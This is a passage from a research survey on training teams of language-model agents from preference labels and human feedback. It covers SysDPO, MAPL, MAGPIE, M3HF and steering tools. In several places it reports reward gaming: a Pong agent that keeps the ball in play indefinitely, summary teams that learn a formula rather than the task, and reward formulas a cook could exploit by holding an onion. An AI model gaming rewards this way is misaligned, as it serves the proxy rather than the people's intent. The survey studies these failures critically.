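The system produced four sequences per request. These formed six pairs, and the sequence with the higher score in each pair was labeled as preferred, which gave 6,000 labels. The score rewards a large, even increase in ratings, so a sequence in the wrong order can score higher than one in the right order. For example, ratings of 0, 1 and 0.9 are out of order but score 0.35, while 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are in order and score 0.2.

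| System | Correct order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | −0.20 |
| Only the image model trained | 38% | −0.03 |
| Only the language model trained | 65% | 0.23 |
| Best of four sequences, no training | 67% | 0.16 |
| Both trained jointly | 73% | 0.25 |

Three random ratings would be in the right order one time in six. Joint training did best, with a gain of 41 points, but training the language model alone gained 33. Training the other model alone gained 6. These separate gains add up to 39 points, almost as much as joint training, so there is little sign that the two models learned to adapt to each other. Generating four sequences and keeping the one with the highest score also came close to joint training, though it takes four times as much work for every request.

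### Two language models and the Orca pairs

In the second experiment, one Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters drafted an answer and another of the same size refined it. The models did not share weights. Wang and colleagues trained them with SysDPO-Sampling on Intel's Orca pairs, a public preference dataset, and compared this with training each model separately by ordinary DPO on the same pairs. GPT-4-turbo judged the answers to 193 held-out instructions. The table gives the win rates against the dataset's preferred answers and against the same two models with prompts but no training.

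| Training | Against preferred answers | Against untrained team |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 12.8% | – |
| Separate DPO | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| SysDPO, first model only | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| SysDPO, second model only | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| SysDPO, both models | 19.8% | 66.4% |

In comparisons with the untrained team, training just one model on the joint result did better than training both separately. Separate DPO teaches the first model to write a good final answer, which may not be the most useful draft for the second model. Wang and colleagues expect separate training to do even worse when the roles differ more. This seems likely for the accounts team, because a dataset of finished programs doesn't show how to write a specification.

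The advantage of training both models over training only the second is less certain. The gaps of 1.7 and 2.5 points amount to about three and five of the 193 answers. Wang and colleagues also report a win rate of 68.5% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 66.4% in the table, so differences of about two points may be chance. For the choice of drafts, diverse beam search scored about 68% and ordinary sampling 66% to 67%, a difference that may also be chance. Using more than two drafts didn't help either method. In a smaller test, two models answered separately and a third combined their answers. After training, this team beat its untrained version 58% of the time.

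Wang and colleagues say that the dataset has 129,000 instructions and that its preferred answers are human-preferred. Other sources differ on both points. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, counts 12,859 pairs and says that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is simply assumed to be the better one in each. *Preference Packing* (2026) also gives about 12,700 pairs and says that these two models were used to build them. When Argilla had GPT-4-turbo compare the answers, it preferred the answer labelled worse in about 2,000 pairs and rated about 4,000 as ties, so it agreed with the original label in only about half of the cases.

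The first experiment used a formula and the second used an assumption about which model writes better, so neither tested SysDPO on human judgments of a team's work.

### Joint training in other systems

Experiments with automatic rewards also suggest that models in a team benefit from training together. In *JADE* (2026), a system that searches documents to answer questions, adding a document selector made the untrained system worse, but after joint training the selector raised the average score from 57.1 to 58.2. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) trained three agents that manage an assistant's memory and found that training them together gave better overall results in fewer total steps than training them one after another.

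Training models on a shared result can also teach them habits that don't carry over to new tasks. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) rewarded a model for building software tools and then using them successfully. This improved its accuracy on familiar kinds of tasks but lowered it on others. Adding a separate score for the quality of the process, given by a language model, produced the best overall results.

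Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each component its own preferences. They run the system up to one component, sample two outputs from it, and run the rest of the system several times from each. They label the output with the better average result as preferred and use these labels to train a reward model for that component. This avoids the problem in the table of wordings and drawing styles because each label holds only for the current versions of the later components. When those components change, the reward models need new labels.

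These reward models picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time, while GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a capable judge apparently can't tell from a component's output alone how useful it will be to the rest of the system. The method guarantees only that no single component can improve the result by changing on its own. The coder and reviewer who both use the local date format already meet that condition. The method also needs many complete runs with automatic scores, while SysDPO can use a fixed set of labels.

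### Teams without a fixed graph

*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) classes SysDPO among the methods that need a fixed, acyclic graph. SysDPO can still handle a set number of repeated steps. If the accounts team always has one round of review, the first program, the review and the revised program are three separate nodes, even though the coder writes two of them. But if the reviewer can keep sending the program back, one run might have three nodes and another thirty. Kimi's orchestrator likewise decides during a run how many sub-agents to create. Wang and colleagues leave such loops and changing structures to future work.

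The product of probabilities doesn't require a fixed graph, because an orchestrator's decision to create a sub-agent is also text, and its probability can be another factor in the product. The probabilities of tool results cancel out of the loss, because training the agents doesn't change how a web page or a compiler responds. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* uses a joint loss of this kind for whole histories with many turns. SysDPO-Sampling is much harder to extend, because it would have to consider every team the orchestrator might have created and everything its members might have written.

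## Training language-model teams on preferences: the MAPL experiments

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, from September 2026, describes a framework called MAPL. Unlike SysDPO, which trains on existing comparisons, MAPL starts without any and collects them as training proceeds. A team of language models attempts some tasks, an annotator picks the better run in each pair, and the team trains on those choices before its next attempts. The researchers, from the Northeastern University group that developed MAGRPO, tested MAPL on writing, coding, tool use and travel planning. O-MAPL, despite its similar name, is a different method by other researchers.

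### The shortage of data

Many large preference datasets exist for single models, but very few exist for teams. Developers could take an existing dataset and give each agent part of every task, but many tasks don't divide usefully. Some of the programming problems Liu and colleagues used with MAGRPO were as small as finding the length of a string, and two agents sharing such a problem learned to wrap one function inside another for no reason. Even if a task can be divided, a particular division may rule out the best answers.

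Datasets that do come from teams usually contain a different kind of label. For example, *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) collected 6,201 samples from games in which several "directors" advise a builder. GPT-4.1-mini played every role, and the preferred advice was whatever the builder acted on, so no person chose the labels.

The preference labels in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) came from people. Eight software engineers took part in simulated social events with four to eight agents. Whenever an agent under their control had to plan, speak or act, they saw three options written by GPT-4o and picked one or wrote their own. This produced 57,239 preference pairs. Each pair concerns one step by one agent, so there is no need to divide credit among agents or steps, but the labels don't record whether the event as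 a whole went well.

Because MAPL compares the team's own runs, its pairs mostly show behaviour that these particular agents can produce.

### Isolated agents and shared context

In a decentralized team, each agent sees only its own context. As with MAGRPO, the agents write at the same time and a program merges their outputs. Such agents can run on separate devices and keep their data there. In a centralized team, every response can depend on the whole record $\mathbf{h}$ of what all the agents have seen and written. The team could be several agents that share everything, or one coordinator that writes for all of them. The centralized experiments used the second setup, with a single larger model writing both agents' parts. The coordinator's results are therefore weak evidence about cooperation between separate agents, and all credit or blame goes to one set of weights.

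### One round of training

Each round starts with the team attempting a set of tasks. A second team or model, the comparator, attempts the same tasks. The annotator then picks the better run in each pair and discards ties. By default, the comparator is a copy of the current team, so the two runs differ only by chance.

From every 20 pairs, MAPL keeps the four whose winning runs have the highest scores. It adds them to a buffer that also holds pairs from earlier rounds, with reduced weight. MARLHF, the method that fits a reward model, worked best when each pair's weight was multiplied by 0.8 every round. MADPO, which trains directly on the pairs, worked best with 0.2. After three rounds, a pair keeps about half its weight in MARLHF and less than 1% in MADPO.

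### One pair of runs through both methods

Suppose two isolated agents plan a trip to Chicago and Detroit. One arranges the route, transport and hotels, and the other chooses meals and sights. In run A, both put Chicago first. In run B, the route again starts in Chicago, but the other agent books the first dinner in Detroit. The annotator prefers A.

MARLHF first fits a reward model $\tilde R$, which reads the team's whole record so far, $\mathbf{h}_t$, and scores the joint response $\mathbf{a}_t$ in each turn $t$. Its loss compares the totals for the winning run $w$ and the losing run $l$:

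$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \tilde R(\mathbf{h}^w_t, \mathbf{a}^w_t) - \sum_t \tilde R(\mathbf{h}^l_t, \mathbf{a}^l_t)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the model initially gives A a total of 0.2 and B a total of 0.3, so it scores the wrong run slightly higher. After some training, the totals are 1.2 and −0.3, and the model gives A a 0.82 probability of winning.

The agents never train on A or B themselves. They write $G = 4$ new plans, and the reward model scores these. With the group-relative update used in MAGRPO, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the loss for the agents is

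$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} w_g \log \pi_\theta(\tau_g)\Big], \qquad w_g = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(\tilde R_g - \bar R\big) - \eta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_g)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\tau_g)$ is the probability of everything the agents wrote in run $g$, $\tilde R_g$ is the run's total predicted reward, and $\bar R$ is the group's mean. Training treats $w_g$ as a fixed number. The factor $G/(G-1)$ corrects for including each run in its own average. If the four plans score 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, the mean is 0.4 and the first term for the best plan is $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.8$. If training has already made this plan 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty with $\eta = 0.1$ is 0.2, which leaves a weight of 0.6. Training uses this same weight to make each agent's part of the plan more likely.

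MADPO trains on A and B directly. With $\rho(\tau) = \pi_\theta(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MADPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\eta\,[\log \rho(\tau^w) - \log \rho(\tau^l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the joint loss from SysDPO applied to complete records, and for isolated agents it again splits into one term per agent. If the route agent wrote identical text in both runs, the two parts of its term cancel, so its weights don't change and only the agent that booked the wrong dinner learns from the pair.

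Unilateral coverage requires these pairs, in which only one agent acts differently. They are rare when agents write freely. Usually the route agent would also have phrased something differently in run A, and MADPO would reinforce that wording too.

### Four tasks

All the main teams had two agents. Two Qwen models with 1.7 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, as in the MAGRPO experiment. Two coding models with 3 billion parameters wrote Python programs, one supplying a helper function and the other the main function. For tool use, two models with 4 billion parameters divided up the function calls needed to answer a request. Two models of the same size planned trips of up to five days, using the roles from the example above.

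The researchers compared these teams with single models of about the same total size, with untrained teams, and with teams trained on the known score used to produce the labels. A "plausible" trip in the table meets common-sense conditions, such as eating in the city where the traveller is that day. A "successful" trip also stays within the budget and meets the user's requests. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

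| Method | Summaries | Code tests passed | Correct tool calls | Plausible trips | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 9.6 |
| Single model, RLHF | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| Single model, DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
| Isolated pair, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 8.3 |
| Isolated pair, MAGRPO on the known score | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 12.5 |
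| Isolated pair, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 13.1 |
| Isolated pair, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 0.0 |
| Shared context, MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 | 14.5 |
| Shared context, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 | 12.5 |

MARLHF improved the isolated pair on every measure. The researchers also report that MAPL comes within a point of MAGRPO on summaries and plausible trips, but that comparison uses the best version of MAPL for each task. MAPL's best trip score comes from the coordinator with shared context, while MAGRPO's comes from isolated agents. When both methods use isolated pairs, MARLHF trails MAGRPO by 7 points on summaries, 10 on code, 21 on tool calls and 6 on plausible trips.

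On tool use, a single untrained model got 47.5% of requests right, more than any isolated pair in the table. Two agents that can't communicate have to guess which calls the other will make. But each makes only about one call, compared with 2.4 for the single model, so the work can finish sooner.

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The test sets contained 16 programming problems, 40 tool requests and 22 trips, so one trip changes the success rate in a single run by 4.5 percentage points. MARLHF's success rate on trips was 13.1% and MAGRPO's was 12.5%, a difference of less than one trip over all five runs.

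### Why MARLHF usually beats MADPO

MARLHF did better than MADPO on four of the five measures for isolated pairs and on three of the five with shared context. By contrast, Bui and colleagues had found that dropping the reward model helped in StarCraft battles, and they describe two-stage training as unstable.

Neither RLHF nor DPO is better in general, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studies a single model. With unlimited labels, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, if the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the ideal behaviour. If the reward model is the weak one, DPO has the advantage. For limited labels, the paper constructs a task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ labels, DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while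 a reward model can achieve roughly $k \log d / n$. If five of 1,000 features matter, these rates are $1{,}000/n$ and about $35/n$, ignoring constant factors.

Isolated agents are a clear case of the first condition. The derivation of MADPO assumes that the team can represent any distribution over runs, and isolated agents can't. Suppose the trip works equally well with either city first. A plan earns 1 if the two agents choose the same order and 0 otherwise. At the start, each agent picks either order half the time, so half of the plans fail. If they put Chicago first with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

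$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

MARLHF tries to increase this number. As soon as one agent leans slightly toward Chicago, Chicago becomes the better choice for the other, and the pair settles on one order. But MADPO can get stuck. When a plan with the same city in both parts beats a mismatched plan, one of the agents learns to prefer that city. If the dataset contains all such comparisons equally often, the preferences for Chicago and Detroit cancel out, and half of the plans still fail. The ideal team would make both matching plans likely and both mismatched ones unlikely, but this requires each agent to know what the other has chosen.

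Collecting new pairs during training can solve this problem, because once the agents lean slightly toward Chicago, they produce more winning plans that start there. In the coding task, MADPO scored 23.0% when all 80 of its pairs were collected before training and 58.5% when the same number were collected over four successive rounds.

This can't fully explain MADPO's poor trip plans, since ordinary DPO also made a single model worse at planning trips. MADPO's training on trips collapsed partway through. The researchers suggest that MADPO mostly imitates the winning runs, so it needs many good ones, while a reward model benefits from variety. MADPO also gives a narrow win the same label as a clear one. *AMATA* (2026), which trains a team to answer questions that need outside knowledge, got better results from a version of DPO guided by preference scores than from other versions.

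MADPO's main advantage is cost. Training the isolated pair to summarise took 7 hours on one GPU, compared with 15 for MARLHF.

### When the learned reward misleads

MARLHF depends on the reward model scoring unlabelled runs correctly, and the training algorithm affects how much the model's errors harm the results. Actor-critic methods train an extra model, the critic, to predict how much reward a run will earn. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* recommends them because averaging rewards over a few sampled runs gives noisy estimates. With the known score as the reward, an actor-critic method with one critic for the whole team produced 84.3% plausible trips, the best result of any method. With the learned reward, the same method produced 37.5%, and its score for summaries fell from 95.2% to 23.9%. The errors accumulated because the critic was learning to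 predict a reward that was wrong and kept changing.

Training on old data also hurts performance. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, MARLHF's scores fell by 15 points on summaries, code and tool calls, and by 7 on plausible trips, when a fixed set of comparisons collected before training replaced new ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had seen the same problem with a single agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. When trained only on early comparisons, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely.

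Adding more comparisons to the fixed set improved results for summaries and tool calls, but it didn't always make up for the comparisons being out of date. In the coding task, one agent did all the work while the other stayed idle, no matter how many pairs the set contained. The untrained coding models hardly ever cooperated, so the set had almost no examples of cooperation to mark as preferred. In trip planning, the benefit of adding pairs faded beyond about 120, possibly because the few good plans made up a smaller share of the data.

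Larger teams were also harder to train. Adding a third agent raised the untrained team's tool-use score from 12.8% to 17.5%, but MARLHF then added less than a point, compared with almost ten for the two-agent team. The reward model had to score longer records but was trained on no more labels. In trip planning, where the third agent took over sightseeing, the trained team of three reached 72.6%, slightly more than the pair.

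### Learning from a better-informed rival

If agents learn from comparisons, a stronger comparator might seem to give them better examples. The researchers tested this by having isolated pairs train against a single model that saw everything. The results were poor:

| Isolated pair and its comparator | Summaries | Code tests passed | Correct tool calls | Plausible trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLHF, isolated comparator | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
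| MARLHF, fully informed comparator | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| MADPO, isolated comparator | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MADPO, fully informed comparator | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

In the coding task, both methods left the pair's score far below the 50.0% it had before any training. An informed comparator can write a helper function and then a main function that uses it correctly. An isolated agent, which sees only its own half of the job, can learn to write a main function like the comparator's, but that function will call a helper its partner didn't write. Similarly, when planning a trip, the comparator can start in either city because it will match the meals to the route, but two agents that copy its habits separately end up in different cities.

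MARLHF doesn't copy the comparator's runs, but it was harmed at least as much on most tasks. The researchers think fitting a reward model first amplifies the mismatch. If the comparator wins most comparisons, the reward model probably learns to tell the comparator's work from the team's. That is of little use for ranking the team's own attempts, which the next stage of training requires.

A larger comparator caused similar problems even when it worked under the same isolation. Doubling the comparator's size cut MARLHF's score from 86.3% to 66.9% on summaries and from 61.0% to 48.8% on code. Small agents may not be able to reproduce what larger ones do well. But with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as comparator, MADPO improved by 6 to 7 points on code, tool calls and plausible trips, although it lost 18 on summaries.

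### The annotator was a formula

The paper's algorithms list a "human annotator", but in the experiments a program supplied all the preference labels. It computed a fixed score for each run and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, so the labels contained no mistakes and no uncertainty about close cases.

The score for summaries, which resembles the one in the MAGRPO experiment, can be far from human judgment. Half of its three points depend on whether the second summary is longer than the first and uses more distinct words, in the right proportions. The formula doesn't compare the summaries with the Reddit post, so two unrelated texts could get full marks even though anyone who had read the post would reject them. For code, the formula gives a bonus when the main function makes real use of the helper, which wouldn't matter to a customer who only wanted a working program.

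The formula also selected the four best pairs out of 20 by the score of the winning run. A person choosing between two runs could not do this, because it requires ranking runs on different tasks against one another. When the true score is unknown, the researchers suggest using a learned reward model or a metric that people set. For summaries, the formula also graded the final test, so a score of 92.9% means the team learned the formula well.

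In the MAPL experiments, teams trained on comparisons learned much of what they would have learned from scores, even though comparisons don't record how much better the winner was. But when a score is available, training on it directly takes less computation and usually works better. MAPL is meant for tasks without a score, and the experiments didn't include any such tasks.

Real labels would differ in several ways. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that people find some kinds of feedback easier to give than others, label less because their time is expensive, and make mistakes. People also disagree with each other. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), three people scored 100 runs in which agents planned trips for groups, using a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores differed from the median of the three by 0.62 on average,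 so two plans half a point apart could easily get opposite labels from different people.

People may judge a run by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones, rather than by its total score. A team that recovers well from a bad start might be preferred under one standard but not the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the two assumptions using artificial labels that fit each of them perfectly. Learning from regret worked better at every dataset size, so the choice of assumption affects the results even when the labels contain no human error.

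With single agents, human labels have often worked nearly as well as computed ones. Christiano and colleagues found that in simulated robotics, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a computed one. Human labels did better in one task because people had instructions to favour robots that stood upright. In most Atari games, human labels did about as well as a set of computed labels 40% smaller. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a later study, found human feedback clearly worse in three games, where people had tried to reward steps that they thought would lead to success and the reward model learned the wrong goal. All these people watched short clips of a single agent. To judge a team, people have to read two long records, or see only the finished product and miss most of what happened.

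A test with people would be feasible. The experiments on buffers used 80 comparisons per training run, which one person could make in under seven hours at five minutes each. The researchers consider it impractical to collect a preference for every agent or every turn, but Gao and colleagues did something close to this for the agents their annotators controlled. Their eight engineers made about 28,000 choices in four weeks, roughly 175 per person per working day. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2 judged that models trained on these choices did better at ten new events on all five measures. Most of the gain came from imitating the outputs people had accepted, before any training on the preference pairs.

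## Human feedback addressed to particular agents

A preference for one of two runs doesn't show which agents should change. A person who has watched the agents work may already know, and several methods let people give feedback on a particular agent.

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of what feedback addressed to particular agents adds, though it used simulated boats instead of language models. Five uncrewed boats defended an island against five faster attackers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already trained the boats to succeed in 85% of runs, but they did not follow rules that an experienced operator might care about, such as keeping out of each other's way.

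### Labelling each boat

In this method, an evaluator looks at one run and labels each boat as good or poor. A reward model then learns to score every good boat above every poor boat from the same run. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, but compares two boats instead of two runs. If two of the five boats are poor, one run supplies $3 \times 2 = 6$ comparisons. A team-level preference label supplies only one comparison and takes two runs. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, boat $i$ then trains on

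$$R_i = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \hat r_i$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the original reward, most of which the boats share, $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score for the boat, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feedback. A boat that breaks a rule loses reward, and its well-behaved neighbours don't.

Kim and colleagues sort feedback into three types: remarks about one boat, such as that it left its area; about relations between boats, such as that their paths crossed; and about how the whole team divides up the attackers. All three types become the same good and poor labels, so the categories help evaluators organise what they see but don't affect the learning. When two boats nearly collide, the evaluator still has to decide whether to blame one or both.

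A remark on the whole team can be lost entirely. If all five boats did badly, the run gives no comparisons because there is no good boat to compare them with. More generally, adding the same number to every boat's reward in a run leaves all the predicted labels unchanged, so the labels carry no information about whether one run was better than another.

The researchers tested one rule of each type. The boats had to stay inside a circle, avoid risky crossings, or match up one-to-one with the attackers. ChatGPT only wrote a script, which labelled the boats from the logs by fixed criteria, although the paper describes its evaluator as a language model. No people gave feedback. The same script also measured how well the trained boats followed each rule.

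| Rule | Reward model's accuracy, team-level feedback | Reward model's accuracy, feedback on each boat | Rule-following before and after training | Island defended after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 84.7% |
| Avoid crossings | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 89.5% |
| One boat per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 88.7% |

Labelling each boat made the reward for the two rules that involve several boats much easier to learn. But Kim and colleagues didn't train any boats on the team-level reward models, so they didn't test whether better reward models lead to better behaviour. The boats trained for 10% longer than the original version, which may explain some of the improvement in defending the island.

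Even with nearly perfect reward models, the boats followed the rules only 5 to 8 percentage points more often. A larger $\lambda$ pushes them harder to follow the rules. With $\lambda$ up to 5, they followed the rules more often and defended the island about as well as before, but at 25 and above, they never defended it successfully. Even then, the boats trained on the circle rule kept getting better at following it, since a boat can stay in its circle and let the attackers through.

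Each reward model learned from 10,000 labeled runs. A person would find it hard to supply that many labels, which would take about 167 hours at one minute per run.

### Comments turned into rewards

People can give far less feedback if they also explain what is wrong. In *M3HF*, training pauses at most five times so that people can watch recordings of the agents and write comments. The main tests used a version of Overcooked in which three cooks have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. GPT-4o assigns each remark to one cook or to all of them, then picks a reward formula from a set of templates and fills in the details. For example, a comment that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion became

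$$r = -\,\|\text{position of the red chef} - \text{position of the onion}\|$$

This reward is highest when the chef is at the onion or carrying it, so a chef that picked up the onion and never put it down would score very well, even though the person presumably wanted the onion in the salad. The feedback can also be assigned to the wrong chef, because the published instructions to GPT-4o number the chefs from 1 to 3 but the sample answer starts with agent 0.

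M3HF limits the damage from bad comments by checking each new reward against the original task. If the team's task score rises after training with the new reward, that reward's weight goes up; otherwise it goes down. Older rewards also lose weight over time. In one test, cooks trained with a false comment that they had nothing to improve did only slightly worse than cooks trained without feedback.

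This check needs a task score, which the shopkeeper doesn't have for her accounts program. It also works against a person's wishes when they conflict with the score. The boats defended slightly worse when they stayed in the circle, so M3HF would probably have reduced the weight of that rule even if the operator wanted it.

In a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks, the average return was 102.7 with the full method and 27.4 with the same learning algorithm and no feedback. Removing the weight adjustment lowered the return to 68.7, and turning the comments into rewards without sorting and structuring them lowered it to 45.3. When people commented only once, at the start, the return was 43.1. They couldn't respond to mistakes the cooks made later, but they also gave less feedback, so the difference isn't only due to timing. The size of the gain is uncertain because another comparison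 in the paper gives 164.8 for the full method on the same task.

The researchers say the comments came from people but don't report who those people were or how many took part. They also tried replacing the human commenters with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Given the same videos, it produced vague advice, such as to improve coordination, which helped little. The human comments named specific mistakes, such as using the wrong vegetable or serving it uncut. Newer models may give more useful feedback.

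M3HF also beat standard methods on most measures in a five-a-side football game, where people typically watched a 60-second clip before commenting. Although M3HF can direct feedback to single agents, some of these comments applied to every player, such as the suggestion that agents should run into space.

### A separate evaluator for each agent

Ranking agents against one another makes sense for the boats, which all do the same job, but not for the planner and the reviewer in the accounts team, whose jobs differ. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, from August 2026, gives each agent its own evaluator, who compares two stretches of the team's work and picks the one in which that agent did better. The method, MAGPIE, fits one reward model per agent and trains the team on the sum of their rewards.

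Suppose the coder's evaluator prefers runs in which the coder saves time by not explaining its code. Skipping the explanation raises the coder's reward by 2 but lowers the reviewer's by 3, because the reviewer struggles to read the program without it. The sum of their rewards falls by 1, so training discourages the behavior the coder's evaluator prefers.

MAGPIE's theory excludes such cases by assuming that a change one evaluator prefers is always better for the team too. It also assumes that any harm to the other agents' rewards is smaller than the gain to the agent that changed. If agents change one at a time and keep only the changes their evaluators prefer, each change raises the team's return. Because the number of possible policies is finite, this process must stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no single agent's change helps. The equilibrium can still be mediocre, as when the coder and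 the reviewer both use the local date format.

Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee. If each of $n$ models is off by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, their sum is off by at most $n\epsilon_r$. Discounting later rewards by $\gamma$ per step makes a long run count as about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Comparing two policies can involve this error twice, so one agent might still gain up to

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

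by changing alone. With three agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 600 times the error per step.

In all the experiments, simple hand-written rules stood in for the evaluators. The rules supplied 300 comparisons per agent in each feedback session, or 1,800 for the largest team, which had six agents. In three small games and a simulated phone factory, MAGPIE's learning curves came close to those of a team trained on the true reward, though in one game its curve rose slightly more slowly and ended slightly lower.

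In the factory, a separate agent ran each of the three stages. The rule for judging the first stage depended partly on the number of phones finished at the end of the line, and it penalized congestion at both the first and second stages. A person judging the first stage would also need to know how it affects the others. Giving each agent its own evaluator reduces what each person has to judge, but they still have to understand much of the team's work.

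MAGPIE also did better than a method with a single reward model for the whole team. But whenever the agents' separate labels conflicted, the researchers gave the single model a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by the task. If three agents' labels were unrelated, they would conflict three times out of four. The random labels may have put the single model at a large disadvantage.

### Changing instructions instead of weights

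Developers can also write the feedback into an agent's prompt, in which case one good observation may be enough. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among subagents, which search the web at the same time. A language model graded the results for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools.

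Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites designed to rank highly in search engines, over better sources such as academic papers and personal blogs. The automatic tests had missed this. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped. Anthropic doesn't report whether the automatic grader was already scoring source quality at that point, so the grader may not have been set up to detect this problem.

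Sometimes the way to correct one agent's mistake is to change another agent's instructions. When the lead agent gave a short instruction such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both studied 2025 supply chains. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt to make it give each subagent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

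The lead agent's prompt also includes guidance on how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research may need more than ten subagents. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi's orchestrator when to delegate, whereas Anthropic's engineers watched their agents work and wrote down rules.

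User complaints were harder to act on. Users reported that the agents missed obvious information, but the engineers couldn't tell whether bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame until they started recording full traces of the runs. Anthropic doesn't give separate measurements for these changes. It says that early changes to a prompt can have large effects, such as raising the success rate from 30% to 80%, so a test with about 20 questions is enough to detect them.

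### Before, during or after a run

Zou and colleagues sort feedback by when people give it as well as by how detailed it is. For the accounts team, the options might look like this:

| When | Feedback to the whole team | Feedback to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The shopkeeper asks for a program that can export to spreadsheets | She adds a test of the export function to the reviewer's part of the plan |
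| During the run | She pauses the work and reminds every agent about exports | She tells the coder which file format her accountant uses |
| After the run | She picks the better of two programs | She marks the planner's specification as poor |

Feedback before a run can prevent wasted work, but the person has to foresee what might go wrong. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that lets users edit the orchestrator's plan, a list of steps in plain language, before the agents begin. Its designers expect that users who have checked the plan won't need to watch the run as closely.

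*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the plan is a graph, and users can select part of it and ask for changes only there. The planner sees only the selected part and its inputs and outputs. This protects the other steps from unwanted changes, but the planner can't adapt the new part to them. The researchers tested the system with 13 people at an industry research lab and separately measured how well language models revise plans. They found a trade-off between getting the selected part right and keeping the whole plan coherent.

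Feedback can rescue a run in progress if someone notices the problem in time. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers pause a team and send a message to one agent or to all of them. They can also edit an earlier message and restart from there, with each agent returned to roughly its state at that point. In Anthropic's research system, however, the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and couldn't redirect them. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model takes the person's place and can return an agent's work with criticism or attach a note for the next agent.

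Feedback after a run can't improve that run's output, but people can give it whenever it suits them. It is also the easiest kind to collect for training.

### The risk of blaming the wrong agent

To say which agent should change, a person first has to find out what happened. In the AGDebugger study, the record of one failed run had 71 messages (6,368 words) and the record of another had 90 (7,230 words). Reading either takes about half an hour at a normal pace, but the six participants who looked for errors had 15 minutes for each. Unlike the shopkeeper, they all had backgrounds in computer science.

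The agent that visibly fails may not be the main cause of the failure. In one run, the agents had to look up a statistic about a baseball player from the 1977 New York Yankees. The web-browsing agent misread a table, which is easy to spot, but the orchestrator's instructions were often too vague and left out steps such as sorting the table first. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* reports that specific roles help people keep track of who is responsible for a task. The roles in the Yankees run were clear, but both agents contributed to the failure.

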